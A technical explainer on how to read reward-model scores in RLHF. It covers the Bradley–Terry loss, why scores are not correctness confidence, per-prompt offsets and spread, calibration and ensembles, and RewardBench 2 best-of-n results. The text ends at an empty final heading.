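# Reading reward-model scores: why they are not confidence, why they differ by prompt, and how to compare them

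## What a reward model's score is trained to measure

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward score, as a measure of how good the response is. It learns from preferences, which are records of which of several responses to the same prompt a person or another AI system liked better. Reward models came into wide use through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of adjusting a language model after its initial training on text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions, then collect preference data for a reward model, and finally optimise the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model. The language model that writes the responses is called the generator.

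A reward score can take any value, including a negative one, so "reward 3.2" beside an answer is not a probability that the answer is right. Readers may still take it to mean that the system is very confident, since many classifiers do output a probability and 3.2 looks large. Rescaling the score to between 0 and 1 would not make it a measure of confidence, because the training data contain no record of how often answers with that score are correct. The information in the training data depends on how developers collect them.

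### Collecting preferences

Before chatbots, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games, training a reward model on comparisons between short clips of behaviour. One experiment instead trained the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward. Predicting comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much from clip to clip. Neither approach was consistently better in the Atari games.

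OpenAI's InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, is the usual historical example for language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors as labelers, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. The reward model's training set covered some 33,000 prompts.

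A ranking doesn't show how good the responses are overall. Ranking four excellent answers produces the same kind of data as ranking four useless ones. OpenAI's labelers also rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and flagged fabricated facts when they evaluated the finished models, but the reward model's training objective uses only the ranked pairs.

A response rated "better" is not necessarily more accurate, either. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness over conflicting aims in the training data, and asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), from an earlier OpenAI project, reports that its comparisons had no unambiguous right answer and that labelers who understood the task in much the same way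 still disagreed substantially. A reward model therefore learns the tendencies of a particular group of raters working under particular instructions.

### From a language model to one number

A language model normally ends in an unembedding layer, which converts its internal state into one value for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. OpenAI built InstructGPT's reward model by taking a language model it had already trained on human-written demonstrations, removing this layer, and training the rest to output a single number. The usual replacement for the layer is a linear head, which multiplies each value in the internal state at the response's last token by a weight and adds up the products. The sum has no fixed upper or lower limit. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) builds its reward models on Google's small Gemma-2B-IT, with a head of 2,048 weights.

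The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the number to the preferences. It assigns each item a hidden positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 is the first strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is the exponential of a reward score, then, as Lambert derives, the probability depends only on the score gap, the difference between the two reward scores:

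$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, r is the reward score and σ is the logistic (sigmoid) function. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) compares the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result but one rating alone predicts nothing.

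Training adjusts the model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

If a reward model scores the first response in a pair 2.0 and the second 0.5, the gap is 1.5. Since σ(1.5) = 1/(1 + 0.223) ≈ 0.82, the model predicts that a rater would prefer the first response with probability 0.82. The loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20, if the rater chose the first response, and about 1.70 if the rater chose the second. A training step widens the gap slightly in the first case and narrows it in the second. The second correction is about four and a half times as large because the size of the correction is proportional to the probability the model gave to the choice the rater did not make.

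Suppose a fraction q of raters prefer the first response. With unlimited data, training would settle where σ(gap) = q, because the average loss is lowest there. The gap then equals log(q/(1 − q)), the log odds of the preference. A gap of 1.5 corresponds to raters who split about 82 to 18. The gap thus reflects how much raters agree as well as how much better one response is. A trivial flaw that every rater notices would produce a larger gap than a grave error that half of them miss.

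InstructGPT's training data had many pairs of responses for each prompt. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses.

Adding 100 to the scores 2.0 and 0.5 would not change the gap, the probability or the loss. Ouyang and colleagues made such a shift after training, so that the labelers' own demonstrations had an average score of zero. In the 2018 Atari work, the researchers also regularly rescaled the reward model's output to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. They chose 0.05 because it kept the later training stable.

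If a response scores 3.2, the implied probability that it is preferred to another response to the same prompt is 0.52 if the other scores 3.1, 0.95 if it scores 0.2, and 0.12 if it scores 5.2. Applying the sigmoid to 3.2 alone gives 0.96, which is the probability of being preferred to a response that scores exactly zero, and there may be no such response.

Some standard descriptions encourage the misreading. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) describes the raw output as "an unnormalized probability of the text being preferred". This is nearly right for the exponential of the score, but normalising that requires a rival response to the same prompt, which the description doesn't mention. (The loss printed in that paper also has the chosen and rejected scores swapped, so training with it would teach a model to prefer the worse response.) Lambert writes that reward models output a probability that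 a text is "of high quality", although his derivation shows that only differences between scores matter. His later comparison of model types is more careful, listing a quality score as the output of an ordinary reward model and reserving the probability of a correct answer for outcome reward models, which are trained on answers labelled correct or incorrect.

### Three quantities that people call confidence

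Correctness confidence is the probability that a single answer is correct by some standard of truth outside the model. This is what most people mean by "confidence", and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a classifier's confidence the same way. A reward score cannot be this probability, because the training pairs do not contain that standard. A labeler given four wrong solutions to an equation can still rank them, perhaps by how clearly they are written, and the best of the four may well score 3.2. Raters often prefer correct answers, so scores and correctness may be correlated on some kinds of question, but measuring how closely requires answers of known correctness.

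Preference probability is the probability that a rater prefers one given response to another. A reward model supplies this probability through the gap between the two responses' scores. Research papers confuse matters by also calling this probability confidence. *WildReward* (2026) passes the gap through a sigmoid with a fitted slope and intercept and calls the result confidence. *CAMEL* (2026) reports that, on a dataset of preference pairs, a reward model's more confident predictions are more likely to be correct. "Correct" here means that the model picked the response the dataset marks as preferred, even though both responses may be false.

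The third quantity is the uncertainty in the reward model's own score. A reward model is trained on a finite number of comparisons, which may include almost nothing relevant to an unusual prompt or style of answer, but it still outputs a score. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods, calls this epistemic uncertainty and notes that standard reward models leave it out because they give a single estimate with no margin of error.

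One common way to estimate it is to train an ensemble, a set of reward models or of reward heads that differ in their random starting values, and to see how far their scores for the same response spread. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* uses ten heads on one shared language model. *RewardUQ* takes the mean of the K members' scores as the reward and their standard deviation u as the uncertainty:

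$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y), \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

It then places bounds at a chosen multiple of u above and below the mean. In the worked pair, scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give a preference probability of 0.82. If each score is uncertain by 0.4 in either direction, the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, which puts the probability between 0.67 and 0.91.

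The members of an ensemble can agree about a preference even when the standard deviation of their scores is large. If one member scores a pair of responses 2.0 and 0.5 and another scores it 12.0 and 10.5, both favour the first response by 1.5, but their scores for each response differ by 10. *RewardUQ* addresses this by adding a term to the ensemble's loss that pulls the scores towards zero, and notes that practitioners often overlook this step.

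*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) instead uses a model that outputs a mean and a variance for each response. During training, the variance shrinks on pairs the model predicts correctly and grows on pairs it gets wrong. *RewardUQ* classifies mean-and-variance models as estimating noise in the preferences themselves, which more data would not remove. Either way, the uncertainty is an additional output, so a score of 3.2 can come with a narrow margin or a very wide one.

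### The generator's token probabilities

Token probabilities are often confused with these numbers. As the generator writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some interfaces display the values for the tokens in the answer. These values measure how likely the generator was to write this text after this prompt. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so a response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability below one in a billion, whether or not it is true. A correct answer also has many possible wordings, which divide the probability among them.

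On short answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, a token probability comes closer to measuring how likely the answer is to be correct. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a practitioner's guide that draws on several earlier studies, Roitman (2026) warns that even these values tend to be unreliable as probabilities, especially after RLHF.

In one family of methods the two kinds of number do meet. Direct preference optimization trains a generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the generator's probabilities then define an implicit reward:

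$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

Here π is the trained generator, π_ref is the generator before this training, λ is a constant and Z(x) depends only on the prompt. The reward measures how much more probable training has made the response, relative to the other responses. The Z(x) term cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Like an ordinary reward score, this reward is not a probability of correctness.

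### Calibration

Whether a stated probability deserves trust is a question of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the example that Guo and colleagues give, a calibrated classifier that makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each should be right about 80 times. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts n predictions into M groups, or bins, by their stated probability, and computes

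$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{freq}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

where |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m, conf(B_m) is their average stated probability and freq(B_m) is the fraction that came true. Say that 100 predictions average 0.90 and 80 of them come true, while another 100 average 0.60 and 65 come true. The differences are 0.10 and 0.05, the bins are equally large, and the ECE is 0.075.

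A low ECE does not make predictions useful. If the preferred response is equally likely to come first or second, a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to every pair has an ECE of zero but does not distinguish good responses from bad ones.

The formula requires a probability and an event it refers to. For a preference probability, the event is that the rater prefers the first response in the pair. *RewardUQ* enters every pair in both orders when it computes the error, because if the chosen response always came first, the event would occur every time and the frequency in every bin would be 1. For confidence in correctness, the event is that the answer is right, which requires different labels. A model can be well calibrated for one of these events and badly calibrated for the other. A raw score of 3.2 is not a probability of any event, so nobody can check its calibration until someone has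 specified the event and fitted a conversion from scores to probabilities.

Ranking responses is a more modest use of the scores, and developers of reward models endorse it within limits. The model card for NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward* describes the output as a single floating-point number that rates the final turn of a conversation. On 1 October 2024 the model ranked first on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, with an overall score of 94.1. For responses to the same prompt, a higher score means higher quality, according to the card, but "the same cannot be said when comparing the scores between responses to different prompts". NVIDIA gives this warning even though it trained the model with both Bradley–Terry comparisons and regression. When a model learns from comparisons alone, the warning applies because the loss leaves an unknown constant, the prompt offset, in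 the scores for each prompt.

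## Why scores for different prompts do not share a scale

Let r be a reward model and let c be any function that assigns one number to each prompt. Define a second reward model r′ by adding that number to every score for the prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

For two responses to the same prompt, the added number cancels:

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + c(x) - r(x,y_2) - c(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

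The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on this gap, so r and r′ have the same loss on every training pair. They also rank the responses to each prompt in the same order, because the order depends only on the signs of the gaps. Zhao (2026) proves the same result for the likelihood of the preference data in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. Each prompt's scores therefore have their own arbitrary zero point.

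Conversely, if two reward models agree on every gap between scores for a prompt x, their scores for that prompt differ only by a constant. Let c(x) be the difference between the two models' scores for one response, y₀. Every other response's score differs from y₀'s by the same amount in both models, so its two scores also differ by c(x). The data determine all the gaps only if comparisons link all of the prompt's responses, directly or through a chain of other responses. If no such comparisons link responses 1 and 2 to responses 3 and 4, the scores of the two groups could shift independently.

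Statisticians who fit a Bradley–Terry model to a single set of items remove the ambiguity with one constraint. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for instance, requires the scores to sum to zero. A reward model that learns only from comparisons within prompts would need one constraint per prompt, or about 33,000 for InstructGPT. OpenAI shifted all the scores after training, but this supplied only one constraint.

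### An example with two prompts

Suppose the two responses to prompt A score 2.0 and 0.5, and the two responses to prompt B score −1.0 and −2.5. Both gaps are 1.5, so the predicted preference for the higher-scoring response is 0.82 on each prompt.

Adding 5 to both of B's scores raises them from −1.0 and −2.5 to 4.0 and 2.5. The gap is still 1.5, so the loss is the same, but both of B's responses now score higher than both of A's (2.0 and 0.5), when previously they scored lower. A developer who accepts every response scoring above 1.0 would keep one of the four before the change and three after it. Comparing responses to the same prompt cannot determine which set of scores is right, or whether either is.

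*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) sorts the uses of a reward score by whether an offset, a constant added to every score for one prompt, affects them. An offset doesn't change which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher, or which response is chosen in best-of-n, where a model generates n responses to a prompt and the highest-scoring one is kept. Offsets also don't change the difference between two generators' average scores on the same prompts, because they add equally to both averages. They can change the result when a developer keeps the top fraction of responses from many prompts or applies one threshold to all of them.

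### Offset and spread

The prompt offset determines where the scores for a prompt lie, and the score spread is how far apart they are. Training constrains the spread. Doubling A's scores to 4.0 and 1.0 keeps their order but widens the gap to 3.0, which raises the predicted preference from 0.82 to 0.95. If raters split 82 to 18, the average loss rises from 0.48 to 0.60, and further training would narrow the gap again. Adding a constant to both scores leaves the gap and the loss unchanged, so the loss gives training no reason to reverse it.

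| Change to the scores | Order within a prompt | Gaps and loss | Order across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one constant to every score | same | same | same |
| Add a different constant for each prompt | same | same | can change |
| Multiply every score by 2 | same | change | same |
| Multiply each prompt's scores by its own positive factor | same | change | can change |

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) measures spread as the variance of the scores that a generator's responses to one prompt receive. Multiplying all scores by a positive factor k multiplies this variance by k² without changing the accuracy of the ranking. The paper therefore normalises the scores before comparing the spreads of different reward models.

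Removing every prompt's offset would still leave differences in how widely scores are spread. A response that scores 1.5 above its prompt's average may be exceptional if the scores for that prompt are close together, but ordinary if they are far apart.

### What a gap measures

Score gaps are in log odds of preference, so 73% agreement among raters corresponds to a gap of about 1.0, 88% to 2.0, 95% to 2.9 and 99% to 4.6.

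One derivation of the Bradley–Terry formula shows why strong agreement need not mean a large difference in quality. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the difference in quality between two responses as a random quantity with a logistic distribution. One can think of the randomness as error in the rater's judgement. If the distribution has mean μ and scale s, the difference comes out in favour of the first response with probability

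$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\mu / s)$$

With s = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry formula, and in general the score gap that fits the raters' choices is μ/s. Suppose that on each of two prompts, one response is better than the other by 2 units of quality. The first prompt asks for a calculation that raters can check, so s is low, say 0.5. The gap is then 4, and 98% of raters prefer the better response. The second prompt asks for a poem, and s is 2, so the gap is 1 and 73% prefer the better response. The score gap is four times as large for the calculation, although the difference in quality is the same.

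*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a more general result. Give the responses any values vᵢ at all, and allow each pair its own multiplier βᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and its own shift ηᵢⱼ:

$$q_{ij} = \sigma\big(\eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j)\big)$$

For any set of values, we can choose multipliers and shifts that reproduce any preference probabilities qᵢⱼ. Even without the shifts, any distinct values will fit if they put each compared pair in the order most raters chose. Reading gaps as amounts of quality therefore requires a further assumption, such as that raters are equally reliable on every pair.

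When they are not, the fitted scores can reverse a majority preference. In an example from the same paper, raters prefer response 1 to both response 2 and response 3 with log odds ε, and prefer response 2 to response 3 with log odds 5ε. If ε = 0.1, the preference rates are 52.5%, 52.5% and 62%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons gives response 3 a score of 0, response 1 about 0.27 and response 2 about 0.33. Response 2 scores highest, even though most raters prefer response 1 to either alternative, because the one lopsided comparison affects the fit more than the two close ones.

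### Why some gaps keep growing

The log odds are finite only if raters disagree. If every rater prefers the first response, the loss is log(1 + e^(−gap)), which is 0.049 at a gap of 3, 0.0025 at 6 and 0.0001 at 9. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so a larger gap always fits the data better. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, analyse this problem for all paired comparisons, including sports results. For some patterns of wins and losses, the best-fitting probabilities are 0 or 1, and no finite scores produce them.

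Unanimous pairs are common in reward modelling, since a pair that only one person has labelled counts as unanimous. A network can still learn a moderate score gap for such a pair if it treats similar pairs alike and raters' choices on those pairs differed. The more closely the network fits individual pairs, the less the similar pairs limit the gap, and the more the gap's size depends on how developers train the model.

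The gap between two responses' scores depends partly on how long the model was trained. In the simplest case, each training step widens the gap in proportion to the probability the model still assigns to the rejected response. The gap then grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to it.

Regularization, an extra term in the loss that discourages extreme solutions, also affects the size of score gaps. If the term is 0.01 times the squared gap, a pair with unanimous labels settles at a gap of about 2.8, for a predicted preference of 94%. With the same labels and a term of 0.001 times the squared gap, the pair settles at about 4.7, or 99%. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models, and adds a term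 to the loss that keeps the best gap finite.

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traced the growth of score gaps inside real networks. The gap between two responses' scores is the product of the length of the head's weight vector, the distance between the responses' internal states, and the cosine of the angle between that difference and the weight vector. Across four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, the weight vector's length stayed close to its starting value of about 1. In the two 3-billion-parameter models whose internal states were tracked, the average distance between the chosen and rejected responses kept increasing during training and varied more from pair to pair. Two reward models trained on the same preferences can therefore give quite different gaps for the same pair, though developers can correct an overall difference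 in scale afterwards by fitting a temperature, a single number that divides every gap.

### What sets the offset in practice

The proof allows any offset for each prompt, but a real reward model scores every prompt with the same weights, so its offsets cannot be set independently. Hong and colleagues explain that the Bradley–Terry model strictly applies only to responses that raters can compare directly, so each prompt would have its own scoring function. A reward model replaces all those functions with one network, so training on one prompt also changes the scores for others.

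A simplified reward model makes the consequences easier to see. Let the score be a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k f_k(x,y), \qquad r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \sum_k w_k\big(f_k(x,y_1) - f_k(x,y_2)\big)$$

Some features, such as the language of the prompt, have the same value for every response to a prompt. They cancel out of the difference between two responses' scores, so the preference loss never changes their weights. If developers set the weights at random before training, the weight for "the prompt is in French" keeps its random value and raises or lowers every score for French prompts. A penalty on large weights would shrink that weight towards zero.

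Other features vary among the responses to some prompts but not among the responses to others. Suppose raters prefer programs that run. The model learns a positive weight for running code from prompts where some programs run and some fail. It then gives a low score to every response to a prompt where all the programs fail. That offset is informative, even though no rater compared those programs with answers to another prompt.

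The same process can also make scores misleading. If raters prefer answers with a safety warning on prompts where only some answers have one, the model learns to reward warnings. A prompt where every answer includes a warning then gets a higher offset, even if the answers are poor. An offset that the loss doesn't constrain may contain useful information, a learned bias and effects of the random initialization, and readers can't tell these apart from the score alone.

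Large networks learn their features as well as their weights, but the loss still doesn't directly change the offset. Hong and colleagues calculate the loss's gradients with respect to the internal states of the chosen and rejected responses, and find that they are equal in size and opposite in direction. On their own, these gradients would raise one score as much as they lower the other, leaving the average unchanged. The average does change during training, but only as a side effect, because both responses pass through the same weights.

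Different training runs can therefore end with different offsets. *RewardUQ* addresses this with a penalty that pulls its ensemble's scores towards zero. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a similar penalty, because the median or minimum of the members' scores is meaningless if their offsets differ. Suppose three members score a response 2, 7 and 12, and the scores differ only because of the offsets. The minimum then always comes from the first member, whatever the other two have learned about the response.

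Training on ratings of single responses directly fixes the offset for each prompt. If a reward model learns to predict a rating from 0 to 4 by minimising squared error, adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt moves their average away from the average rating and increases the loss. The model can still estimate offsets badly on new prompts.

Comparisons between responses to different prompts would also help. When a rater compares a response to prompt A with one to prompt B, the score gap includes c(A) − c(B), so the loss depends on the offsets. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical requirement to restrict comparisons to a single prompt. It argues that comparisons across prompts could yield more consistent labels, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality and are easier to tell apart. However,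 it is hard to give raters a clear question, since someone who prefers a good poem to a correct tax calculation may be judging the requests as well as the responses.

### How much scores vary between prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much of the variation in real scores lies between prompts. They used six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to score the validation set of HelpSteer2, a public dataset of responses that people rated for helpfulness. The validation set has two responses to each of 519 prompts. Three of the models were trained on pairwise preferences and three on ratings of single responses.

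The calculation treats each score as the sum of a prompt effect, which all responses to the prompt share, and a remainder specific to the response. If these have variances σₐ² and σₑ², the between-prompt share is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate it as an intraclass correlation. In the usual form, with n responses to each prompt,

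$$\widehat{\text{share}} = \frac{B - W}{B + (n-1)W}$$

where B is n times the variance of the prompts' average scores and W is the average variance within a prompt. Subtracting W in the numerator corrects for the fact that averages of a few responses differ somewhat by chance. For the original scores of prompts A and B, the averages are 1.25 and −1.75, so B is 9, W is 1.125 and the estimated share is 0.78. Two prompts are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how it works. When each prompt has two responses, the share is close to the correlation between their scores, or how well one response's score predicts the other's.

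| Reward model | Learned from | Between-prompt share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | ratings | 0.34 (0.24 to 0.43) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | preferences | 0.45 (0.36 to 0.53) |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | ratings | 0.51 (0.41 to 0.60) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | preferences | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.60) |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 0.57 (0.47 to 0.68) |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | preferences | 0.64 (0.57 to 0.71) |
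| Human ratings | | −0.01 (−0.11 to 0.10) |

Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the models' scores, but about none of the variance in the human ratings. The models' scores for two responses to the same prompt were much more alike than their scores for responses to different prompts. The human ratings showed no such difference.

The free offset cannot be the whole explanation, because the models that learned from ratings also have large shares. URM has the lowest share, and its documented training data include HelpSteer2. This would be expected if it had learned the right averages from the ratings, but one model is weak evidence.

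Much of the variation also seems to come from the responses. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same fixed instruction, the six shares were still between 0.44 and 0.59. The models no longer had the original prompts as input, so their scores must have depended on something that responses to the same prompt have in common. Length explains little of this, since adjusting for it lowered the shares by at most 0.05.

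A large share is not an error in itself. Human ratings of response complexity in HelpSteer2 have a share of 0.63, presumably because difficult questions call for complex answers. The right share for helpfulness also depends on the data. On the original HelpSteer dataset, human helpfulness ratings have a share of 0.26, while 18 models had shares between 0.45 and 0.65.

The share also doesn't show which reward model would select better responses from many prompts. Any transformation that preserves the order of all the scores leaves the selection unchanged, but it can change the share considerably. For example, replacing each of the four original scores for prompts A and B with its exponential lowers the share from 0.78 to 0.38, but the top two responses are still both from A.

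The selection can also change while the share stays the same. Adding 6 to B's original scores gives 5.0 and 3.5. The prompts' averages are still 3 apart, so the share is still 0.78, but the top two responses are now both from B. Outside ratings of the responses' quality are needed to tell whether that is an improvement. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's selection tests, the model with the lowest share did not pick the most helpful responses.

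## Comparing responses to the same prompt

A prompt offset doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt. A developer can score each response with the same reward model, rank the responses by score and act on the ranking.

The inputs must match in everything except the response. *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, gives standard code that feeds in the prompt and response as one text. If a developer scores one response with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) and another without it, the prompts differ and their offsets no longer cancel. Cutting one response short at a length limit also changes its last token, and therefore its score.

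Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write best-of-n, or keeping the highest-scoring of n responses, as

$$R = [r_1, r_2, \dots, r_N], \qquad S(R) = \arg\max_{j \in [1,N]} r_j$$

If four responses to the same prompt score 1.2, 3.2, 2.9 and −0.4, the second ranks highest. Selecting it does not change the generator, but a developer can train the generator on the top-scoring responses to many prompts, a method called rejection sampling.

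The same scores can also supply a chosen–rejected pair for preference training. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert mentions UltraFeedback, a public dataset that pairs highly rated responses with poorly rated ones. Here, the response that scored 3.2 would be the chosen one and the response that scored −0.4 the rejected one. Pairing 3.2 with 2.9 would be riskier, because a small error could reverse their order.

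Ranking all the responses correctly is harder than picking the best one. On *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports, one 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of four reports 52% of the time but ranked all four correctly only 24% of the time. Random guessing would be right 25% and 4% of the time.

Different reward models' scores do not share a scale, so Malik and colleagues converted them to ranks within each prompt before comparing the models. They found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on, or from closely related models. This bias does not cancel out when the responses being compared come from different language models.

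### Why comparison is the usual use

Comparing responses to one prompt repeats the task that the reward model learned in training, and it cancels the prompt offset. People can also often agree on which of two answers is better even when they cannot agree on a grade for either. For example, a strict rater might grade two answers 2 and 3 out of 5, and a lenient one might grade them 4 and 5, but both prefer the second answer.

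Common practice is consistent with this argument but does not prove it. According to Lambert, almost all developers train on pairwise choices and keep ratings only as extra information, yet he calls the pairwise format "a convention, not a law". He also argues that judging an answer is far easier than writing one, but this does not show that choosing between answers is easier than grading them. Raters who choose between answers still often disagree, as InstructGPT's labelers did. Their choices also depend on the form they fill in. Some forms allow a tie, while an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early Claude models made raters favour one answer even when both seemed equally good.

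A more direct test gives one judge the same responses in both formats. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100, and also read each pair together and chose A, B or a tie. The separate scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, while the direct choices were ties on 3.9%. When they favoured one response, the separate scores matched the reference labels 75.2% of the time and the direct choices 81.1%. On the 3,662 pairs where the separate scores tied but the reference labels differed, direct choice was 78.5% accurate.

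Direct comparison lost its advantage in a smaller test of choosing the best of four responses. When GPT-5 judged 40 prompts, scoring each response separately achieved 79.8% of the possible improvement over a random choice, while comparing every pair achieved 68.6%. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, on 100 prompts, the figures were 26.2% and 12.3%. Both tests used AI judges, so they are only indirect evidence about people. Most of the gain in the larger test came from breaking ties, which suggests that direct comparison helps most when grades are too coarse to separate the responses.

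### How RewardBench 2 tests best-of-n

*RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark for reward models, consists of pairs of responses in which one is verifiably better. A reward model's accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the better response the higher score. Best-of-n extends this comparison to more than two responses, and the best one must outscore all the others.

For most prompts, RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model scores one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%. A model that scores the correct response above each incorrect one 90% of the time would score it above all three 73% of the time if its errors were independent (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). The errors are not independent, since a low score for the correct response can lose all three comparisons, but the calculation still helps explain why models score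 about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The new prompts are also harder.

The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality (475 prompts), precise instruction following (160), maths (183), safety (450), focus (495) and Ties (102). For instruction-following prompts, the correct response obeys a constraint that a program can check, such as "Answer without the letter u". For focus prompts, the incorrect responses answer a slightly different question. For maths, the researchers took the most common answer from a group of models as correct, then checked every item by hand.

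The Ties prompts have several correct answers each. "Name a color of the rainbow", for example, has seven. A reward model gets credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one. It gets further credit if the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Suppose red scores 3.1, green 2.9 and violet 2.2, while brown, which is wrong, scores 1.8. The order is right, but the correct answers differ by up to 0.9, while violet beats brown by only 0.4. Training a generator with these scores would reward it more for switching from violet to red than for switching from brown to violet.

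The table gives some of Malik and colleagues' published results from 2025. Newer models may do better. Each domain score is a percentage, and the average weights the six domains equally.

| Model | Type | Average | Factuality | Instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | reward model | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
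| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | reward model | 76.1 | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 88.3 |

A reward model with only 8 billion parameters has the highest average in the published results, although Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in maths. All five models did worst on precise instructions. The judges, which are language models that write out their verdicts, had a small advantage because Malik and colleagues tested each one with two methods and reported whichever worked better. In one, the judge rated each response separately from 1 to 10, and in the other it picked the best of all four together.

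The RewardBench 2 scores that other papers report are not always comparable. *EnGRICH* (2026) and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leave out the Ties prompts. Doing so would lower the average of the 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model from 76.1 to 73.6. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each set of four responses into three pairwise comparisons. If each comparison counts separately, a model that ranks the correct response second scores 67% on that prompt instead of zero.

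Malik and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts practical results by using 113 reward models for best-of-16 on seven existing tests, including maths, coding and factual questions. The reward models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on these tests. The researchers chose a fairly weak generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT, because stronger ones gave more correct answers, which made the reward models' choices matter less. The benchmark may therefore predict best-of-n results less well with a strong generator.

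### Agreement between prompts and within them

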